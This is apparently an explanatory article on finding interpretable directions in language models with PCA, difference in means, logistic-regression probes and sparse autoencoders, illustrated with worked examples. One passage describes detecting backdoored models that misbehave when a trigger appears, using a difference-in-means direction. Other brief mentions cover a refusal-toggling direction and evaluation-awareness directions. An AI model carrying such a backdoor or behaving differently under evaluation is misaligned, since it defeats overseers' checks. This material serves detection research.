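# Principal components, logistic-regression probes, sparse autoencoder features and transcoder circuits as ways of finding interpretable directions in language models

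## What is an interpretable direction in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers represent, and interpretability research tries to work out what information they carry. Much of this research builds on the observation that a property a person can name, such as "this text is about finance", often corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. Texts with the property lie further along the direction than texts without it. Researchers call such a property a concept, and a direction that tracks one is an interpretable direction.

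### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can depend on the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. A common choice for the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

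Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out a rescaling step,

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so at any depth it is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays there until a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

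An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain a hundred times more neurons than the stream has dimensions to carry their results. The stream also has no special axes. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically. So there is no particular reason for the 17th number in the residual stream to mean anything by itself. Inside an MLP layer, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it is at least reasonable to hope that a single neuron stands for a single thing.

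### Measuring and moving along a direction

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a text of 200 tokens gives 200 such points at each layer. A direction is a vector in the same space, usually scaled to length 1.

A small example shows how to measure an activation along a direction and how to move it along one. Let the activation be h = (2, 1, 5) and the direction be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To measure h along v, we take their dot product by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. If v tracks "about finance", this token's finance reading is 2. To move h along v, we add a multiple of v. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4, 5) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. The third number doesn't change because the third entry of v is 0.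 Moving the original h along a direction orthogonal to v, such as (−0.8, 0.6, 0), would leave the finance reading at 2, because orthogonal vectors are at right angles and have a dot product of zero.

The best vector for measuring a concept, its reading direction, can differ from the vector that the model adds to represent it, its writing direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the two using the example of "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose a model represents "cat" by adding multiples of (1, 0) and "happy" by adding multiples of (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The dot product with cat's writing direction, (1, 0), gives 5, which is too high because it includes the contribution from "happy". The dot product with (1, −1) gives the correct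 value, 2, because that vector is orthogonal to the writing direction of "happy". For clean measurement, a concept's reading direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the writing directions of the other concepts, but the writing directions need not be orthogonal to one another.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. One formal version appears in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026): an activation is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of nearly orthogonal directions,

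h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where the weights α change with the text and the directions v do not. The idea goes back to word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an argument from design. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of what a network computes is multiplication by matrices, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step. A concept stored in some more tangled form would take several.

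*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent everything they use as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some things that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single direction describes. Even that case is open to argument, because *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) notes that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses correlated one-dimensional features. It is hard to see what would refute the weak version, since one can always say that a counterexample is not among the things networks represent linearly.

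Whether a concept appears to have a linear direction can also depend on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but those trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The board was linearly readable, but in terms the researchers had not first considered. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. In the models examined, the relation between a country and its capital has a linear form, while the relation between a company and its chief executive, which the data mention less often, does not. Mathematical proofs that training favours linear structure cover only a model's last layer, and nobody has a good explanation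 for why experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers instead.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". In practice, it is probably best to treat linearity as an approximation that works well for many concepts but must be checked for each new one.

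### Superposition, and why single neurons are hard to read

If concepts are directions, a space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 that are exactly orthogonal. A model that writes fluent text about law, chemistry and football presumably needs more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost orthogonal. The number of almost-orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept slightly changes the readings for others, which is called interference.

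A model can store more concepts than it has dimensions because concepts are sparse, meaning that any given text involves very few of them. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial quantities, standing in for concepts, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all five quantities were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network stored only as many quantities as it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

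Shi and colleagues describe a smaller case in which a single number represents two concepts. The first concept adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so its sign shows which concept is present. This fails only when both occur together and cancel to zero, which happens in one text in 10,000 if each concept appears independently in 1 per cent of texts. At that frequency, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each concept. The best linear readout recovers only 50 per cent, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

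Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions a layer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts it represents, so a layer can in principle hold far more concepts than it has neurons. The number of dimensions also grows with the number of concepts present at once, roughly as its square if a dot product has to read them, but only about in proportion to it if a nonlinear procedure is allowed.

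Superposition would explain why single neurons are so often hard to interpret. If five concepts have directions spread around a plane whose axes are two neurons, each neuron must respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call being polysemantic, and most concepts affect both neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts each align with one of two neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the directions are still orthogonal and nothing is in superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and not an established fact. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

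### Four ways of looking for directions

The methods differ in whether they need labelled examples and in whether they return a direction, a dictionary of many directions, or a chain of causes.

Principal component analysis needs no labels and returns orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It can return at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. Logistic regression needs examples labelled as having or lacking a concept, and returns the one direction that best separates the two groups. A classifier fitted to activations in this way is called a probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and returns a dictionary, a large set of learned features of which only a few are active on any token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on one middle layer of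 Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. A transcoder also learns a dictionary without labels, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. This lets researchers link features across layers into an attribution graph, which estimates how features affected one another and the output. Each graph covers the model's behaviour on only one example. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes getting from such graphs to a general account of the model as a central unsolved problem.

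Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders find directions without labeled data, but someone then has to read the texts that score highly on each direction and decide what it means.

### Detecting, steering and discovering

People use directions for detection, steering and discovery, and a method can be good at one of these and poor at another. Detection means deciding whether a known concept is present in a text, for instance to flag dangerous requests. Steering means changing what the model writes by adding a direction to its activations or fixing the strength of a feature. Discovery means finding something in the model that nobody had thought to look for. A method that starts from labelled examples is at a disadvantage in discovery, because whoever wrote the labels already had the concept in mind.

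The usual score for detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two positives score 5 and 2 and two negatives score 3 and 1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. One advantage of the AUROC is that it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. But it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. With an AUROC of 0.99 and a million harmless messages, an average of about 10,000 harmless messages will score above a randomly chosen harmful one.

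A score also holds only for the kind of data used to measure it. Distribution shift means that a method is tested on a different kind of data from the kind it was fitted on. A finance probe fitted on newspaper articles may respond to newspaper prose as much as to finance, and nobody will notice until they test it on chat messages.

A direction sometimes still works on prompts very different from those used to find it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on models with a planted backdoor, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then misbehave. The researchers averaged the activations on prompts in which the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for "no", and used this difference in means as a detector. The prompts included no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the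 detector still picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers' explanation makes this result less impressive, because they suggest that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many different directions would separate them.

### Why finding a direction does not show that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that later parts of the model use it. The probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the concept, or the information may be left over from an earlier step. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in untrained networks with random weights. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and Templeton and colleagues test the two separately for their SAE features. They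 first check that the concept is in the text whenever the feature is active, and then that changing the feature's strength changes the output in a related way.

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention, such as erasing the direction and checking whether the model gets worse at tasks that should depend on the concept. In the earlier example, subtracting 2v from h = (2, 1, 5) gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose reading along v is zero. A direction can be easy to detect without being important. In work by Gurnee and others that Shi and colleagues review, disabling a single neuron that detects French text raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million parameters by 8 per cent. In a model about a hundred times larger, disabling one such neuron raised the error by 0.2 per cent.

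Interventions also have limits. If erasing a direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, so the test does not prove that the model wasn't using that information. Even a successful intervention does not show that the direction fully explains the behavior. Researchers have found a single direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model, perhaps not yet found, may also contribute to refusal.

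## How do principal components and logistic regression each find a direction?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, while logistic regression finds a direction that separates activations by their labels, so the two can return very different directions on the same activations. A two-dimensional example is enough to show why.

Suppose that a model's activations contain only two numbers and that half the texts in a collection are about finance. The finance texts have an average activation of (1, 0) and the other texts an average of (−1, 0), so the two groups differ only in the first number. Around its average, each group forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the covariance matrix

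S = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 4]].

The entries 1 and 4 are the variances of the first and second numbers, and 1.5 is their covariance. Suppose the second number tracks how formal a text is. Formality then varies widely and is unrelated to finance, but the first number still rises by 1.5/4 = 0.375 on average for each unit of formality.

### Principal component analysis

PCA begins by subtracting the mean activation m from every activation, which centres the cloud on zero. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix

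C = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ,

whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the j-th and k-th centred numbers. For a vector v of length 1, the variance of the readings along v is vᵀCv. The v that makes this variance largest satisfies Cv = λv, which means that multiplying by C stretches it without turning it. Vectors with this property are the eigenvectors of C, and the stretching factor λ, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance along the vector. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the largest variance of any direction orthogonal to the first, and so on down the list. Reversing an eigenvector gives another equally valid one, so the sign of a component carries no information.

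PCA is more than a century old. Barez and colleagues mention an early use on neural networks in 1991, when Elman used it to follow a small network's activations word by word through a sentence. *Representation Learning* (2012) points out that a basic linear autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, learns essentially the same representation as PCA.

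In the finance example the overall mean is (0, 0). The gap between the two group averages adds 1 to the variance of the first number, so C = [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 4]]. Its largest eigenvalue is 4.80, with the eigenvector (0.47, 0.88). This first component accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance and consists mostly of formality. If we call a text "finance" whenever its reading on this component is positive, we classify 59 per cent of texts correctly. The same rule applied to the second component, (0.88, −0.47), classifies 91 per cent correctly, although that component accounts for only 20 per cent of the variance. PCA ranks it second because it orders components by variance and does not use the labels.

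The variance a concept adds also depends on how common the concept is. If a share p of the texts are about finance, the gap between the averages adds p(1 − p) × gap² to the variance. With a gap of 2, that is 1 when half the texts are about finance and about 0.04 when one in a hundred is.

The same thing happens in real models. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, some coherent and some contradictory or paradoxical. At layer 12, the first principal component accounted for 92.2 per cent of the variance and was almost perfectly correlated (0.99995) with the length of the activation vector. When Lee scaled every vector to the same length, the component's share fell to 26.1 per cent. At layer 18, the different kinds of statement did not form separate clusters in a plot of the first two components. A logistic probe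 at that layer still separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Difference in means

The simplest method that uses labels is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. In this example, that gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The reading along this direction is the first number, and its sign gives the correct label for 84 per cent of texts.

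The errors come largely from formality. For example, a very formal text about something other than finance might have the activation (0.6, 4). Its first number is positive only because formality raises it, but difference in means classifies the text as finance. The method uses each group's average and ignores how the group scatters around it.

### Logistic regression

A logistic-regression probe turns an activation into a probability. It takes a dot product with a weight vector w, adds a constant b, and passes the result through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

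p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training chooses w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a finance text and 0 for any other. If the text is about finance, only the first term counts, and the loss is small when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. No formula gives the best w directly, so an algorithm improves it step by step. At each step it computes the average of (p − y)h over the examples and moves w the opposite way. An example that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently has p close to y and hardly affects the step. Difference in means, by contrast, gives every member of a group the same weight.

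For two equally common Gaussian groups with the same covariance matrix S, the ideal weights have a formula, w = S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the group averages. In the example this gives (4.57, −1.71), which points the same way as (8, −3). A classifier with these weights labels 93.5 per cent of texts correctly, the highest accuracy possible on these data. The AUROC is 0.62 for the first principal component, 0.92 for the difference in means and 0.98 for the ideal logistic direction.

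The −3 corrects for formality. Each unit of formality raises the first number by 0.375, or 3/8, so subtracting 0.375 times the second number from the first removes formality's contribution. This leaves the gap between the groups at 2 but reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.66. For the formal text at (0.6, 4), the corrected first number is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and the probe gives the text a 1.6 per cent probability of being about finance.

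### Why the best reading direction is a poor writing direction

The ideal probe puts a substantial weight on formality even though the two groups are equally formal on average. The weights are therefore not evidence that the model represents finance partly as informality. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain imaging, with one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second that picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second sensor from the first is the best way to recover the brain signal, but it gives both sensors equally large weights, so a surgeon who used those weights to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

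The same mistake matters when someone adds a direction to an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the average non-finance activation, (−1, 0), gives the average finance activation, (1, 0). Adding a quarter of (8, −3) changes the first number by the same amount but also makes the activation less formal, giving (1, −0.75). If later layers use the second number, the model's output may change in ways unrelated to finance.

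Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction a filter and the writing direction a pattern, and they prove that multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, up to its length. In the example,

C(8, −3) = (2 × 8 − 1.5 × 3, 1.5 × 8 − 4 × 3) = (11.5, 0),

which is the direction of the difference in means. Each entry of the result is the covariance between one number in the activation and the probe's reading. The second entry is zero because the probe has subtracted formality so exactly that its reading no longer varies with it.

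In language models the two directions can lie much further apart. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones, and 0.94 for (8, −3) and (1, 0). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two directions for 150 probes on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The median cosine between the probe's weights and the pattern was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, while the pattern and the difference in means had a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also varied more than the pattern when each probe was trained five times on overlapping sets of questions. The two least similar versions of each probe had a median cosine of about 0.83 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern.

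This makes difference in means the more natural starting point for a writing direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that, on true and false statements, difference in means classified about as accurately as logistic regression and its directions had more causal influence on the model's outputs. But the direction still depends on the examples. If the finance texts were also more formal, their average would include that formality, and multiplying by the covariance matrix would not remove it.

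### What L2 regularisation changes

With 4,000 numbers per activation and only 200 labelled texts, a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The cross-entropy loss then has no minimum, because making the weights larger always lowers it. L2 regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights.

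The penalty changes the direction as well as the length of w. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out how for linear regression, which predicts a number by minimising squared error. If one describes the activations by their principal components, the weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can receive a large weight from a chance covariance. With 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, chance alone typically produces a weight of about 0.01 on an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 1. If the component's standard deviation is 0.01, the figure is about 1.

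As the penalty grows, the variance in the denominator matters less and the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target. For two equally common groups, the weights then point along the difference in means. Regularisation thus turns the probe from the best reading direction towards the writing direction. In the finance example, a linear regression on labels of +1 and −1 with λ/n = 4 gives the direction (8, −1.5), halfway between the reading direction (8, −3) and the writing direction (8, 0), and classifies 91 per cent of texts correctly. Under a very strong penalty, the weights in logistic regression also become proportional to the covariance with the target.

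Emneby and colleagues compared probes with and without regularisation on Meta's Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 prompts to fit probes that predict a person's birth year from the activation at the last token of the name. They then replaced one person's reading along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The unregularised probe had the lower prediction error, 0.07 against 0.25, but swapping readings along its direction left the squared error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the regularised probe's direction lowered the squared error to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically to make the swaps work lowered it to 6.4.

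Emneby and colleagues measured the unregularised probe's prediction error on the same examples they used to fit it, so the low error is less impressive than it looks. They chose the penalty that made the swaps work best, and a stronger one worked less well. Someone who chooses the penalty by prediction accuracy alone may not get the same benefit.

### When principal components do find a concept

PCA finds a concept when that concept is the largest source of variation in the data, and researchers can choose data to make it so. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) does this with linear artificial tomography (LAT), which runs PCA on differences between pairs of activations.

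One method using principal components first places each text in a template containing a question about the concept, such as how much truthfulness the text contains, and records the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. It then pairs the texts, subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, scales every difference to length 1 and takes the first principal component of the differences. For a behaviour such as honesty, both texts in a pair contain the same statement, with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other.

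For behaviours, the formula also reverses the subtraction in every second pair. This matters because PCA begins by removing the mean. If every difference were honest minus dishonest, their mean would be the honesty direction, and centring would remove it. With alternating signs, the mean is close to zero, and honesty becomes the main source of variance.

Pairing helps only if the two texts in each pair have something in common. The difference between two activations drawn at random has twice the covariance matrix of a single activation, so its principal components are the same as before. In the finance example, random pairs would again give (0.47, 0.88), apart from the effect of scaling. Suppose instead that each finance text is paired with a closely matched non-finance text, so that their deviations from their group averages have a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting one activation from the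 other then removes most of the formality. Without scaling the differences, the first component becomes (0.996, 0.087), and its accuracy rises from 59 to 81 per cent. If the match were perfect, PCA would give the difference in means.

Zou and colleagues found that random pairs often worked well, probably because their template makes the concept a major source of variation at the last token. They typically used 5 to 128 pairs. With 50 training pairs, LAT directions picked out the more probable of two events in 92.6 per cent of tests and the riskier of two actions in 90.7 per cent. They used some labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign of the direction, although they describe the method as unsupervised.

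Averaging also reduces irrelevant variation. Replacing the individual finance and non-finance texts with averages over 25 texts from the same group reduces the variance within each group by a factor of 25, and the first component becomes (0.998, 0.068). This requires knowing which texts belong together, but not what distinguishes the groups. For example, one could compute an average for each character a model can play and run PCA on those averages.

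Matched pairs also let us check whether a single direction describes the concept, by seeing whether the differences within pairs point the same way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable when they did.

### Why later components are hard to read

Even when the first principal component has a clear meaning, the later ones often don't, because each must be orthogonal to all the earlier ones and the model's concepts may not be orthogonal. Take the earlier model that writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and suppose their strengths vary independently and equally. The first component is (0.85, 0.53), which lies between the two directions and rises with both concepts. The second is (−0.53, 0.85), which rises with "happy" and falls with "cat". Someone reading the texts that score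 highest on the second component would find happy texts without cats, and might wrongly conclude that the model has a concept for that combination.

Another problem arises when two components have almost the same variance. Rotating both within the plane they span then changes their variances very little, so a slightly different collection of texts can produce noticeably different components, though the plane stays much the same.

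*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives an example from an image-generation model. For each of four concepts, the researchers removed the top five principal components one at a time and regenerated the images. Most of these removals made no coherent difference to the images. PCA was a baseline for the paper's own method, and image models may differ from language models, but requiring the components to be orthogonal would cause the same difficulty in both.

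### Accidental correlates and control tasks

Logistic regression uses anything in the activations that predicts the label. If the finance texts came from annual reports and the others from chat messages, the group averages might be (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The ideal logistic direction would then change from (8, −3) to (2, 1), giving formality a positive weight. It would classify 86 per cent of those texts correctly, but only 70 per cent of the original collection, where formality is unrelated to finance. The accuracy of difference in means would fall further, from 85 to 58 per cent.

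Lee's experiment on Gemma shows how researchers try to rule out such explanations. Lee wrote the 85 statements in 17 families and kept each family together when splitting the data, so the probe was never tested on a rewording of a case it had trained on. Classifiers given only the number of tokens, or only the words and letter sequences, scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so neither length nor vocabulary explains the probe's 0.79. But Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for an incoherent one, so the probe may have picked up some other trait of the controls.

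A probe may also learn the task on its own, using the activations only to identify the current word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that memorises "walk" as a verb without using grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to test for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels have no pattern, a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

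They ran the test on ELMo, a language model that reads text one word at a time with a recurrent network instead of a transformer. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra layer mainly made the probe better at memorising. Penalising large weights, shrinking the hidden layer and using fewer training examples could all improve selectivity. Dropout, the most popular form of regularisation for probes at the time, did not do so consistently.

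Later papers questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the task removes the ambiguity that makes real language difficult, so a lookup table can solve it for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task was substantially lower with a random model than with the trained one. The score therefore depends both on how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations and on the probe's capacity to memorise.

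Control tasks also don't detect accidental correlates. A finance probe that relied on formality would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. Detecting that error requires test data in which formality and finance are uncorrelated.

### Labels, data and computing

None of these methods needs much data by the standards of machine learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair setting the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering, used 144 examples per concept.

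| Method | Labels | Examples in one study | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | None for fitting | 85 statements (Lee) | Leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix |
| LAT | A few, for the sign and the layer | 5 to 128 pairs (Zou and colleagues) | PCA on differences within pairs |
| Difference in means | One per example | 16 pairs (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*) | Two averages and a subtraction |
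| Logistic regression | One per example | 144 texts (Wu and colleagues) | Repeated small adjustments to the weights |

PCA on n examples returns at most n − 1 components, and estimating the lower-variance ones reliably takes many more examples than the activations have dimensions. A logistic probe can be fitted to fewer examples than dimensions, but then the choice of regularization penalty largely determines the direction it finds.

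Finding the directions takes much less computation than collecting the activations. Running a model with 7 billion parameters on a single text of 200 tokens takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications. Forming the covariance matrix for principal components from 10,000 activations with 4,000 numbers each takes about 160 billion, and a thousand training passes of logistic regression over the same activations take roughly 80 billion. Difference in means needs only one pass of additions. Projecting a token's activation onto a direction takes 4,000 multiplications.

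Labeled examples used to be the expensive part of training a probe, but another language model can now write them, though only if someone can already describe the concept. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini generate theirs for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent.

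## How does a sparse autoencoder find features without labels?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds each of a model's activations by adding together a few directions from its dictionary. Training searches for a dictionary that can rebuild the activations accurately using as few directions as possible for each one. If an activation is the sum of a few concepts' writing directions, those are usually the directions that best meet this goal.

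### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose that activations contain only two numbers and that a model represents three concepts along directions of length 1, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each text involves exactly one of the concepts, at strength 1, and the three are equally common.

PCA cannot find these directions. The covariance matrix is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], so the variance is 0.5 along every direction in the plane. PCA still returns two orthogonal directions, but sampling noise determines which ones. No two of the three concepts are orthogonal, so PCA could match at most one of them.

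Each concept gets a feature that takes the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction and uses ReLU to set negative results to zero. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the features' strengths are 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results gives the original activation, (1, 0). This works for any one of the three concepts at any strength, because the interference from a single concept is always negative here and ReLU removes it.

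The feature values are wrong when concepts occur together. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The feature values are then 0.5 for each of the two concepts, and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half of the original vector. If all three concepts are present at strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), so the features can't detect any of them.

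The method therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that concepts rarely appear together. If three concepts each appear independently in 1 per cent of texts, only about 1 per cent of the texts containing any of them contain more than one. If each appears in 30 per cent of texts, about a third do.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A real SAE has to learn its directions. It has two parts, an encoder that computes how strongly each feature is active and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

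fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version, and b is a learned offset that acts much like the mean in PCA. Each feature has an encoder vector eᵢ (its reading direction), a decoder vector dᵢ (its writing direction), and a constant cᵢ. A negative constant keeps the feature off until its dot product is large enough.

In the three-concept example, the reading and writing directions are identical. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, required this in most of their SAEs, partly to make clear which direction to call the feature's. Most later SAEs let the two differ. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, started each pair equal and let training separate them. Letting them differ is useful because, as in the earlier example of "cat"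 and "happy", a good reading direction overlaps little with the writing directions of other concepts.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise, on average over many activations,

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, is an L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity by penalizing the total strength of the features.

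Minimizing reconstruction error alone would not find the three concepts. A dictionary of four features that point right, left, up and down can rebuild every vector in the plane perfectly. Rebuilding d₂ takes "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, a total strength of 1.37. d₃ needs the same total, and d₁ needs only 1. The average is 1.24, compared with exactly 1 for a dictionary containing the three true directions. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty on total strength distinguishes them.

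An SAE could cut the penalty in half without changing ĥ by halving every strength and doubling the length of every writing direction. Lieberum and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the writing directions to length 1 after every training step.

The encoder is deliberately simple, consisting of one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU. Finding the sparsest combination of dictionary directions that rebuilds a given vector is a hard search problem, and better algorithms exist for it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several in *Towards Monosemanticity*, but chose the SAE because it scales to billions of activations and resembles an MLP layer. The resemblance matters because a much stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the model's own layers cannot extract.

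### What ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU change

The L1 penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strongly its features are active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single concept is present at strength a and the SAE assigns it activation f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a concept at strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and one at strength 0.3 gets 0.2. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with an L1 penalty and believed that shrinkage significantly harmed them.

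Two later designs avoid it by separating the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty on strength is necessary. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. The penalty then counts active features instead of adding up their strengths:

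loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features).

A feature costs λ whether its strength is 0.5 or 50, so there is nothing to gain by understating it.

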